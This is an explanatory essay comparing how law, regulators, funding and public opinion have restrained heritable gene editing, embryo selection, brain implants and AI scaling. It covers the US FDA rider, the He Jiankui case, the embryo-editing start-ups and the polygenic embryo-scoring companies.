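# How political feasibility affects which routes to advanced intelligence are pursued

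## Four routes to greater intelligence and what counts as restraint

The world could gain greater intelligence than it has today in several ways. Parents could have children with edited or selected genes, surgeons could connect brains to computers, and companies could build larger AI systems. Governments have treated these routes very differently. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he made the first gene-edited babies. Meanwhile, AI development draws hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and in most countries a company can start training its next system without anyone's permission.

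Political feasibility means how far law, funding, professional opinion and public feeling let a technology go ahead, as distinct from whether it works. The route that met the least resistance has also worked best so far, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead is due to politics.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared five paths to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online guide to the book, lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans in practically every field, a much higher standard than greater intelligence than we have now, and he did not expect every path to reach it. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's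 argument, shows that biological enhancement may produce a weak form of superintelligence and that brain-computer interfaces will probably never lead to superintelligence.

Whole brain emulation (slicing and scanning a preserved brain, then running a model of it on a computer) can be set aside because nobody can yet do it for a human brain. Networks and organisations can also be set aside because no law stops people from organising themselves better. Biological cognition needs to be split in two because lawmakers treat editing embryos differently from selecting them.

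Bostrom argued that having several paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that we eventually get there. One commenter on *SRG 4*, the guide's next instalment, objected that the paths are neither many nor independent. Even if Bostrom is right, blocking one path can change which path gets there first, and he cared about that order. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he suggested that the most attractive course might be to enhance human cognition first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of intelligent machines. He accepted that smarter computer scientists would also make the machines come sooner. So far, machine intelligence has mostly advanced ahead of human cognitive enhancement.

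### The four technologies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy. A guide molecule steers an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, where the enzyme either cuts the strand or, in the newer method of base editing, changes a single letter. If this happens in the fertilised egg before it divides, every later cell can carry the change, including those that become eggs and sperm, so descendants can inherit it. Somatic editing changes only a patient's body cells, so people who have had it can still pass their disease mutation to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* (2026). This is part of the medical case for heritable editing.

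*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June that scientists had already edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. A New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). Intelligence is a much harder target than a single-gene disease because it depends on thousands of DNA variants with tiny effects. An editor would have to know which variants cause the difference, then change a great many at once without damaging anything else. Bostrom discussed one version called "spell-checking", which would remove the small harmful mutations that everybody carries. Whatever the method, the gain would go to a later generation rather than to the adults who paid for it.

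Embryo selection alters nothing. An IVF clinic creates several embryos, takes a few cells from each and reads the DNA, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. For a trait such as intelligence the choice would rest on a polygenic score, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_i$ is that variant's effect, which researchers estimate by comparing DNA with test results or schooling across large numbers of people. The parents would pick the embryo with the highest $S$. A couple with five embryos can only choose among the combinations of their own genes that those five happen to carry.

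Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects from selection alone over fifty years. They thought very large changes would need a second technology, eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. With these, a laboratory could breed from its best embryos, select among the offspring, and repeat, passing through several genetic generations before any child is born. Bostrom calls this iterated embryo selection, and here too the gain goes to the next generation, one child at a time.

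A brain implant is a surgically placed device that reads signals from the brain or stimulates it. In a common type, electrodes pick up electrical activity and software translates it into commands for a machine. *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* (Scientific American, 2026) describes a coin-sized implant that sits on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. Unlike the genetic routes, an implant would improve a living person and would not be inherited.

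It is less clear how a brain–computer interface would make that person cleverer. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) lists the hopes, which include instant access to stored information, steadier attention and translation by thought, and then the obstacles. The best implants have about 1,000 electrodes, each detecting a few neurons, so they reach fewer than one in a million of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. Worse, neuroscientists do not know which neurons to stimulate, or in what pattern, to improve something like memory. Progress so far has been in restoring lost abilities. Between 2021 and 2023, the speed at which paralysed patients could communicate through implants rose from 15 words per minute to 78, a remarkable gain for them but still slower than ordinary speech. Bostrom had similar doubts and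 added that eyes, ears and fingers already carry information in and out of the brain well, so a faster connection may not help if the bottleneck is inside the brain.

AI scaling improves a machine. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, then train it further on tasks where they can score the result. Networks have become more capable as developers have given them more computing power and data. More computing power also helps after training, because a system can work longer on a problem or many copies can work on it at once. Copying a trained system takes minutes, while a child with better genes needs around two decades to grow up. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that massive computing power could partly substitute for mathematical insight. He disliked this prospect because it would let people succeed without understanding what they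 had built. His example was genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by trial and error. They only loosely resemble today's neural networks, but his worry still applies fairly well.

### Measuring restraint

The political filter is the combined effect of law, funding rules, professional norms and public opposition on which technologies people pursue. A binding restraint is a rule or norm that stops someone who is able and willing to go ahead. Many rules in the filter don't meet that definition. For example, a ban on embryo editing stops nobody from editing for intelligence today, because nobody can do it, but it may well stop a company that wants to correct one disease gene.

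This definition can miss some of a ban's effects. Over decades, a ban keeps investors and young scientists away, so fewer people become able to do what it forbids. A rule that seems to restrain no one today can therefore still be part of the reason the technology doesn't exist.

Restraints also differ in strength. A five-step scale, from weakest to strongest, is enough for the comparison:

1. No rule. Only general law applies, such as product safety and liability.
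2. Professional norm. Colleagues, journals or medical societies disapprove, and going ahead costs a person their reputation.
3. Funding limit. The government will not pay, but private money may.
4. Licence or approval requirement. A gatekeeper, such as a drug regulator, has to agree first.
5. Prohibition with penalties.

The form of a rule can mislead about which step it restricts, and the main American rule on heritable editing is the best example. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an exemption, which normally takes effect 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. Section 734 of US Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the spending law for fiscal year 2026, forbids the FDA to use its money even to acknowledge an application for research that creates or modifies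 a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The law then treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day period cannot start and the exemption cannot take effect.

The rider is formally a funding limit, but in practice companies need an approval they cannot apply for. A company that went ahead without it would be breaking federal drug law, so the rider belongs with the prohibitions. It is also temporary, since it lapses unless Congress renews it, and fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House's bill for 2027, which passed in June, repeats the clause. They add that such research may not be widespread, so it is unclear how many people the rider is stopping.

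Elsewhere the prohibition is clearer. Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* summarises a 2020 survey of 106 countries, of which 75 prohibited heritable editing (five with possible exceptions), 28 had no relevant policy, and none permitted it. The survey counted policy documents, not only criminal statutes, so not all 75 necessarily make the practice a crime. Germany, Canada and Australia have statutory prohibitions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), and most EU countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that bans heritable editing.

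By contrast, 56 countries in the same survey had no policy on laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy, while 11 permitted it and 23 prohibited it, four of them with exceptions. The United States does not federally fund research that creates or destroys embryos, but it allows private funding.

Research and clinical use therefore need separate columns, and so do treatment and enhancement. Enhancement means improving someone beyond the correction of a disease or disability. The line is unclear (an IQ of 90 may or may not count as a deficit), but regulators rely on it, and it is decisive for brain implants. FDA guidance on testing implants covers patients with paralysis or amputation. The agency rejected the first request for a trial from Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, in 2022, and agreed the next year. In November 2026 it allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage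 trial that can support an application to sell a device, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China's regulator went further on 13 March 2026 and approved an implant for sale to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*.

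Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, found no country with clear and specific rules for non-medical implants, so they want a moratorium on selling them. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), a review of memory implants, describes the same gap. Healthy people still can't freely get implants, because companies currently build the devices to pass medical review. They are more likely to get them through the route described in *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, in which a company wins approval for a narrow medical use and doctors then apply the device more broadly, possibly for cognitive enhancement.

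Of the four routes, embryo selection faces restrictions that vary most by country. British clinics need a licence from a national fertility authority and may test only for serious conditions. The United States has no federal statute on which traits parents may select for, so the advice of medical societies is the main check.

AI fits the scale least well. The European Union requires developers of the largest models by law to assess and report on serious risks, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building a bigger model. The scale has no step for a law like this, so the table counts it as no rule. China requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, which is a form of approval, but it applies to release, not training.

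| Route | Who or what improves | Research | Treatment | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | A child and its descendants | From no rule to prohibition; funding limit in the US | Prohibition in most countries with rules | Same as treatment |
| Embryo selection | A child | No specific rule on developing scores | Licence in Britain; professional norm in the US | No licence available in Britain; professional norm in the US |
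| Brain implants | The person who has the surgery | Approval for human trials | Approval | No specific rule |
| AI scaling | A machine | No rule on training; company safety policies work as a professional norm | Approval for medical software | No rule on building a more capable system; registration before public release in China |

The right-hand column matters most for which route arrives first, and its ratings range from the top of the scale to the bottom. There are four main explanations for this difference. Some people attribute it to moral opposition, because the public recoils from designing children but not from data centres. Others point to gatekeepers, since fertility medicine and brain surgery already had regulators when the new techniques arrived, while software had none. A third group thinks money and rivalry explain it, because AI developers can sell what they build within months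 and governments fear falling behind other countries. A fourth group holds that the difference is a matter of choice, and that governments could still restrain AI as they restrained gene editing if enough people wanted them to.

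## The view that moral opposition stopped heritable gene editing

The simplest of the four explanations is that heritable editing stopped because people thought it was wrong. Its defenders can point out that ethicists distinguished treating a patient from changing that patient's descendants decades before anyone could do the second. The memory of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, made this distinction persuasive. Legislatures then wrote it into law, and by the time a practical editing tool arrived in 2012, much of Europe had already banned its use to start a pregnancy.

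The history supports most of this argument, but the last step is doubtful. A law against a practice may not be the reason nobody does it, and few people have been both able and willing to try.

### A line drawn before the technology

John Evans, who helps to run an ethics institute at the University of California, San Diego, explains how the line between somatic and heritable editing arose in *The slippery slope of the human gene editing debate* (Oxford University Press, 2020). He starts some sixty years earlier with eugenicist scientists who hoped to use the new knowledge of DNA to make people healthier, more intelligent and more virtuous. A consensus later formed against them. Doctors could change a living patient's genes to remove disease (somatic editing), but nobody should try to change the species (heritable editing).

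Evans pictures the debate as a slope, with healing sick people at the top and a society that designs people for particular purposes, as in the novel *Brave New World*, at the bottom. Each step down makes the next slightly more likely because people get used to the last one. Scientists could take the first steps in good conscience as long as something would stop them further down. For about fifty years they relied on the somatic line, which separates changes that affect only the patient from changes that pass to children. Biology determines which side of the line a change falls on, whereas people can argue forever about what counts as a disease. The line also let researchers develop somatic therapies while reassuring the public that they believed in limits.

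*Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering*, a New Atlantis essay that opposes heritable editing, cites a 1971 article in *Science* by the bioethicist Leon Kass. Kass thought people would more likely engineer future generations for eugenic ends than for therapy, and urged "caution, restraint, delay, abstention". Worries about descendants were already prominent by 1985, in debates ahead of the first trials of somatic gene therapy, according to Lunshof (2015), in *Human germ line editing*. But the consensus against heritable editing was never complete. After bioethics became a distinct field in the 1980s, some bioethicists argued that the duty to relieve suffering counted in favour of heritable treatment, as *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes.

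People often trace scientific restraint in this area to the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where geneticists who had paused some of their experiments discussed how to manage the risks. The meeting is weak evidence for the moral explanation, because the experiments joined DNA from different organisms in the laboratory, the main fear was that dangerous microbes would escape, and work resumed once the scientists had agreed on safety rules. Later scientists adopted Asilomar's procedure, in which researchers meet, hold back for a while and set conditions for going on. David Baltimore, one of its organisers, chaired a similar meeting on embryo editing forty years later.

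The laws are much better evidence. Under Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, anyone who artificially alters the genes of a human germ-line cell faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the 1997 European treaty, allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore rules out enhancement, even in a single adult, and heritable editing, even for the gravest disease. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites Article 13 as a sign of broad agreement, at least in Western countries, that germline interventions should be banned.

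When these legislators acted, there had been no accident and no company had a product, so it is hard to see what moved them except a view about right and wrong, and perhaps some fear of the unknown. But no one had a strong reason to oppose the ban, since no patients were waiting for the treatment and no employer would have to close. The early laws therefore show that moral opposition was enough to produce a ban when nobody was pushing the other way, but not that it would win against a strong interest.

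The prohibitions spread widely. The main count is still the 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, which found prohibitions in 75 countries, five of which allow possible exceptions. The New Atlantis's figure of seventy leaves out those five. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on that scale. The closest update is Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), which reported in November that still no country had a law explicitly permitting the practice.

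### The summit and the spending bill

In 2015 scientists in China reported that they had used CRISPR, the guided cutting tool used in most gene editing, on human embryos. The embryos could not have developed into babies, but many people felt the researchers had crossed a boundary. American scientists and Congress both responded within the year.

The scientists held an international summit in Washington that December, convened by the national academies of the United States, Britain and China. *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, by Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, quotes the summit's main conclusion that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight.

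The second condition matters more here because, under the 2015 statement, even a perfectly safe technique would have to wait for society to agree. But the organisers gave no test for when society had agreed, and they had no power to punish anyone who went ahead regardless.

Congress had acted first. In June 2015 House members proposed the clause that became the appropriations rider on heritable editing, and it took effect with the spending law for 2016. The rider is about 100 words long and is nicknamed the Aderholt Amendment after the representative who introduced it, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

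The rider works only by keeping the FDA from receiving applications. It creates no crime and does not mention doctors or parents. Any penalties for going ahead without permission come from the general law on unapproved drugs. If the rider lapsed, the FDA could consider applications again but could still reject them on safety grounds, so gene-edited babies would not immediately become lawful. The United States would move one step on the scale of restraint, from prohibition to an approval requirement.

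The essay in The New Atlantis treats this clause and similar laws abroad as a democratic decision, and argues that scientists should accept it. That is a lot to infer from one paragraph in a spending bill of some 1,600 pages. Members vote on the bill as a whole, mostly for reasons unrelated to embryos, and annual renewal may show only that nobody powerful wants the clause removed.

The 2019 dispute is more informative. Lobbyists for the fertility industry asked House Democrats to drop the rider, and nearly succeeded. They wanted to offer a procedure that combines genetic material from three people so that children do not inherit certain diseases of the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing parts. They had no plans to use CRISPR. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's chief lobbyist called the clause "an antiscience rider" that kept the FDA from doing its job. After negotiations,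 the House Appropriations Committee restored the rider by a nearly unanimous vote. For once an organised interest had opposed the rule, and politicians of both parties still supported it. The interest group was fairly small, though, and the vote came only months after the He Jiankui scandal. Members of both parties also agreed that Congress should deal with the subject properly instead of arguing about it every year, but it has not done so.

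The last renewal that can be confirmed is in the funding law for fiscal year 2026. According to LegiList's summary, that law funded most agencies only until 30 January, but funded the agriculture division, which includes the FDA, for the whole fiscal year. When Congress passes a stopgap instead of a full-year law, it normally keeps the previous year's conditions, so a rider like this one tends to survive unless lawmakers deliberately remove it.

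### He Jiankui and the weakening of the line

Just before the second summit, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, the organisers learned that one of their invited speakers had already made gene-edited babies. He Jiankui had edited embryos to alter CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and a woman had given birth to twin girls a month earlier. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, both members of the organising committee, write that they did not know of the experiment when they invited him. Some members questioned him privately, and the committee then let him speak to an audience of about 400 people, nearly 100 reporters and photographers, and more than a million viewers online. Baltimore spoke immediately afterwards, called the work irresponsible and added, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

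The chairman's admission is correct. He Jiankui was able and willing to go ahead, and the norm his colleagues had written down three years earlier did not stop him. The norm therefore failed its only clear test as a binding restraint. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, and his three-year sentence has probably discouraged others more than any statement could. There is still no proof that the edit protected the twins from HIV.

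Condemnation was nearly universal, but the scientists who condemned the work did not all defend the conditions set in 2015. The Hong Kong committee said in one statement that clinical use remained irresponsible "at this time" and that the time had come to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. The pathway was to include standards for evidence, competent practitioners, enforceable rules of conduct and partnerships with patients, but the list omitted broad societal consensus, the second condition of 2015. Other prominent scientists wanted a firmer stop. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that in 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, while supporting laboratory research.

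Evans (2021), in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing*, argues that the line between somatic and heritable editing held for nearly fifty years before it failed. Ricks (2021), in *Are we ready?*, quotes Evans's judgement that the distinction "has lost its power" in the mainstream British and American debate. Evans's best evidence is that the leaders of the Hong Kong summit, as he reads them, implicitly agreed with He Jiankui that heritable editing is acceptable in principle, provided it is safe and the researchers protect their human subjects. He argues that their objection was to how and when He Jiankui had done it.

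Evans's explanation is that the line had gone undefended for too long. While heritable editing looked impossible, nobody needed a good argument against it. When CRISPR made it look possible, scientific groups published position papers that defended the line mostly on grounds of safety, an argument that no longer applies once the technique is safe. He calls such conditions "speed bumps" as opposed to barriers. He thinks the other candidates for a barrier are no stronger. A parental right to choose would allow cognitive enhancement, and the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, which could cover almost anything.

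The published record largely fits this view. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of position statements from around the world, found that most opposed heritable editing "at the current time". Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016), in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, concluded that the moral case for pursuing heritable editing to prevent disease is stronger than the case against. In 2018, shortly before the news from Hong Kong that gene-edited babies had been born, Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics judged that the practice could be morally permissible if it did not worsen social division or disadvantage. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes the practice, replied in *Genetically modifying future children isn't just wrong*, accusing the council of defying worldwide agreement and the laws of many nations.

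Evans may underrate the objections that do not depend on safety. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that parents might edit reluctantly, because others were doing it. His example is a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels almost obliged to change a future child's skin colour. A safer technique would increase that pressure. The committee of the third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" because safety standards were missing, but also because governance and ethical principles were not in place and public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their leaders wrote that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research, and that enhancing a privileged few could create a new branch of human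 evolution.

These societies also had a practical reason to speak up. Their members develop somatic therapies, and a scandal in a fertility clinic could easily damage public trust in all gene editing. Evans describes the same use of the line in its early years, so it is difficult to say how much of the profession's opposition is moral conviction and how much is self-protection.

The New Atlantis is harsher, arguing that scientists used the summits to talk themselves into heritable editing while appearing to agonise over it. Since the existing policy is a ban, the essay argues, calls for further debate can only lead to loosening it. It points out that Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, has written that she does not believe there is an ethical defence for an outright ban. The pathway language of 2018 fits this suspicion quite well, but the 2023 statement does not, because scientists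 who only wanted permission would hardly have asked for more governance five years later, when they had better tools.

Evans and The New Atlantis describe the same change, though they disagree about what should happen. The scientists and ethicists who drew the line have partly abandoned it, but the laws based on it are still in force. If moral opposition restrains heritable editing today, it does so mainly through those laws and the politicians who keep them.

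### Whether the restraint binds

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempt to make gene-edited babies since He Jiankui's, but they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". Their caution is sensible, because there are at least two other reasons why nobody has tried again.

One barrier to heritable gene editing is that the technique is not good enough. An editing tool injected into a fertilised egg may change some of the resulting cells and miss others, or change them differently, leaving the embryo a mosaic of genetically different cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a clean result is weak evidence about the rest, and checking every cell would destroy the embryo. In 2020 a commission of the American and British academies found it "difficult to envision" a way round this. South African scientists at a meeting in October 2026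 still called mosaicism a major unresolved obstacle, even though researchers had by then reported more precise editing of embryos.

The other reason is that few people need heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing offers something new only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. That is too few to support a business. The academies' commission estimated that editing could help up to 200 couples in India with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

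Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, showed a slide at a 2025 conference in Berkeley that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement," and told the audience that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. So the large market, if there is one, is for enhancement, which attracts the most opposition and which nobody yet knows how to deliver. The conference's organiser, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, hopes that a more intelligent generation could help humanity survive advanced AI. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises one of the start-ups, wants to begin with serious disease but can see others moving on to intelligence or athleticism if editing proves safe.

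Private licence terms also restrict heritable editing, and surveys of national policy do not cover them. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company might therefore find a country that permits heritable editing and still lack the right to use the best tools, at least wherever the institute's patents apply.

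The embryo-editing start-ups that began appearing in 2024 are the first real test of this view since He Jiankui's experiment. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had spent six years in the field, said he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take embryo editing to the clinic until 2025, when several companies wanted to at once.

The California company Bootstrap Bio was raising money in June 2025, about 18 months after it was founded, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). It was the company most open about enhancement, and asked on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. By its own account, it ceased operations late that year. In New York, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched the Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, in August 2025. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the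 light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company announced its scientific advisers in October and had closed by March 2026. Tie blamed conflict between the co-founders. A news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the two closures to money and internal conflict.

Neither company blamed the law. Companies often fail for these reasons, and it would be a mistake to credit the ban with the closures. But funding is hard to separate from the law here, because Bootstrap Bio was asking investors to pay for years of research towards a procedure that no American clinic could lawfully offer. Some investors must have declined for that reason, though nobody outside the company can know how many.

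Tie immediately started a new company, Origin Genomics, which announced in March 2026 that it would correct severe inherited diseases, work only in the United States and put its research under an independent ethics board. By September, Stein reported, it was suggesting that the country might reconsider the prohibition. Its predecessor had also campaigned to revise the rider and a separate ban on federal funding for embryo research. Companies rarely put effort into changing rules that don't affect them, so these restrictions probably mattered to Tie's companies.

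Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded of the four. The Independent reports that it has raised $30 million, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive was quietly working towards the birth of an edited child and had considered doing the work in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denies this and says it does only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

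The best sign that the American rule binds someone is that people are looking for more permissive countries, which they would have little reason to do if they could get permission at home. Chase Denecke, a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio, talked of running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. Berry suggested transferring edited embryos abroad, and thought a well-funded team could do it in 12 to 24 months. Amato's estimate in June 2025 was three to five years, and the three professional societies' was far longer. No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, so news reports that call it legal in the Emirates probably mean that no rule there clearly forbids it. A government could close such a gap quickly if a birth there caused a scandal.

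The same search also shows the limits of the legal explanation. Somebody with money could have gone to one of the 28 countries without a relevant policy at any time since 2018, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has. Poor technique and weak demand explain part of this. Reputation probably explains some of the rest, because a doctor who does the work abroad still has colleagues, journals and patients at home. The memory of eugenics also persists. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), several bioethicists described the new companies as a modern version of eugenics. Hank Greely of Stanford told NPR that when Silicon Valley brings its habit of breaking things to reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies".

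The restrictions may also have affected who does the work. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, argues that limits on federal funding have left much American embryo research to private interests, and contrasts this with Britain's more structured oversight. She and Emily Packard Dawson call for credible international oversight in an article published in October, described in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Hurlbut is more positive about the rider. He says it has "held a line" and bought time for a public discussion, although he thinks scientists have less appetite for that discussion than they used to.

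### South Africa's withdrawn guideline

In South Africa, moral opposition had an effect even though the law on heritable editing is unclear. The National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. Scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and asked for wider consultation. Their criticism led the council to withdraw the section in 2025, without a court order or a scandal like the one after He Jiankui's announcement.

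Section 57 of the National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, and lawyers dispute whether it also covers heritable editing. The council holds that neither the Act nor its own 2024 guidelines authorise heritable editing as a therapy. In October 2026 scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Pretoria to begin a national consultation. They did not decide whether to permit the practice, and one of the meeting's published conclusions was that safety alone would not settle the ethical questions.

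Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, proposed at the meeting that heritable editing be treated as part of the reproductive autonomy that South Africa's constitution protects. He drew on a recent South African court ruling about choosing a child's sex through IVF. Under his proposal, the state would have to justify restricting heritable editing, whereas for fifty years the burden has mostly been on those who wanted to do it. If a court accepted his argument, moral disapproval alone might no longer be enough to keep a ban in place.

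## The view that existing gatekeepers decide: embryo selection and brain implants

Medical researchers in South Africa need ethical approval before they experiment on people, so the country's ethics council could change the prospects of heritable editing by withdrawing one section of its guidelines. A company training an AI model doesn't need comparable approval. Supporters of the gatekeeper explanation think this difference matters most. They believe a technology slows down when it needs permission from a body that is blamed for harm but rarely for delay.

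Embryo selection is a good test of the view that existing gatekeepers decide which routes are pursued, because clinics in different countries can use the same technique under very different rules. Brain implants are a different test, because the same regulator would have to judge both treatment and enhancement.

### Why a regulator prefers to wait

The usual example is thalidomide, a sedative that was on sale in Europe when its American distributor applied to the FDA in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Doctors elsewhere then discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Officials don't receive such honours for approving a good drug a year sooner, and patients who suffer because of a year's delay seldom find out. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner,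 Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but, as far as he could find, none about a failure to approve.

A little algebra shows how far this can push a decision. Suppose an official thinks a product has probability $p$ of doing serious harm. If the official approves it and the harm happens, the blame is $H$. If the official refuses a product that would have been safe, the blame for the delay is $D$. Someone who only wants to avoid blame will approve when

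$$pH < (1-p)D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

If harm and delay bring equal blame, the official accepts up to a 50% chance of harm. If harm brings nine times as much blame as delay, the limit falls to 10%, even though the product is just as useful.

The blame regulators face for delay can rise, though. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency loosened its rules. Those patients knew what they were waiting for and had a great deal to lose. If the gatekeeper explanation is right, regulators will be more lenient toward treatments with organised patients than toward enhancements, because few people will protest over a small IQ gain they might have had.

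### How American companies came to sell intelligence scores

*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies have offered polygenic scores for embryos since 2019. Genomic Prediction was the first to sell them, and in 2021 it announced the first baby whose parents had used such scores to choose the embryo. The company reported only disease risks. Orchid, which reads almost the whole genome of each embryo, entered the market in December 2023, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Designer Babies* (2024).

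Both companies refused to predict traits such as height or intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author declares a conflict of interest, says they could easily have done so. In June 2025 a third company, Nucleus, found a way around their refusal. Parents could ask Genomic Prediction for their embryos' raw genetic data and forward it to Nucleus, which would predict height, eye colour, IQ and handedness. Herasight followed in July with its own IQ predictor, and says that using it to choose among five embryos adds about six IQ points.

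| Company | First embryo scores | Predicts intelligence | Price reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | 2019 | No | $3,250 for five embryos |
| Orchid | December 2023 | No | $2,500 per embryo |
| Nucleus | June 2025 | Yes | $8,999 for up to 20 embryos |
| Herasight | July 2025 | Yes | $50,000 for any number of embryos |

Genomic Prediction's price comes from Astral Codex Ten. The other prices come from The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*, NDTV's *Controversy Erupts As US Startup Offers Opportunity To 'Genetically Optimise' Future Babies* and a Guardian report reproduced in Lead Pakistan's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos*. Parents also pay about $15,000 for each round of IVF. Only 2–3% of American babies come from IVF, so the companies' market is small unless they can persuade fertile couples to use it too.

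Under the 2025 arrangement, a clinic took cells from the embryos, a laboratory read the DNA, and Nucleus only ran calculations on the resulting data file. That last step looks much more like software than medicine, and American regulators have little involvement in it.

The FDA tried to extend its regulation to the laboratory step. It regulates test kits as medical devices, but for decades it mostly left alone any test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. In October 2023 it proposed to end this exception, and its final rule of May 2024 would have phased in device controls for most such tests over four years. Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas held that the agency had exceeded its powers because these tests are not "devices", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*. The FDA did not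 appeal, and that September it restored the regulation's earlier wording, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

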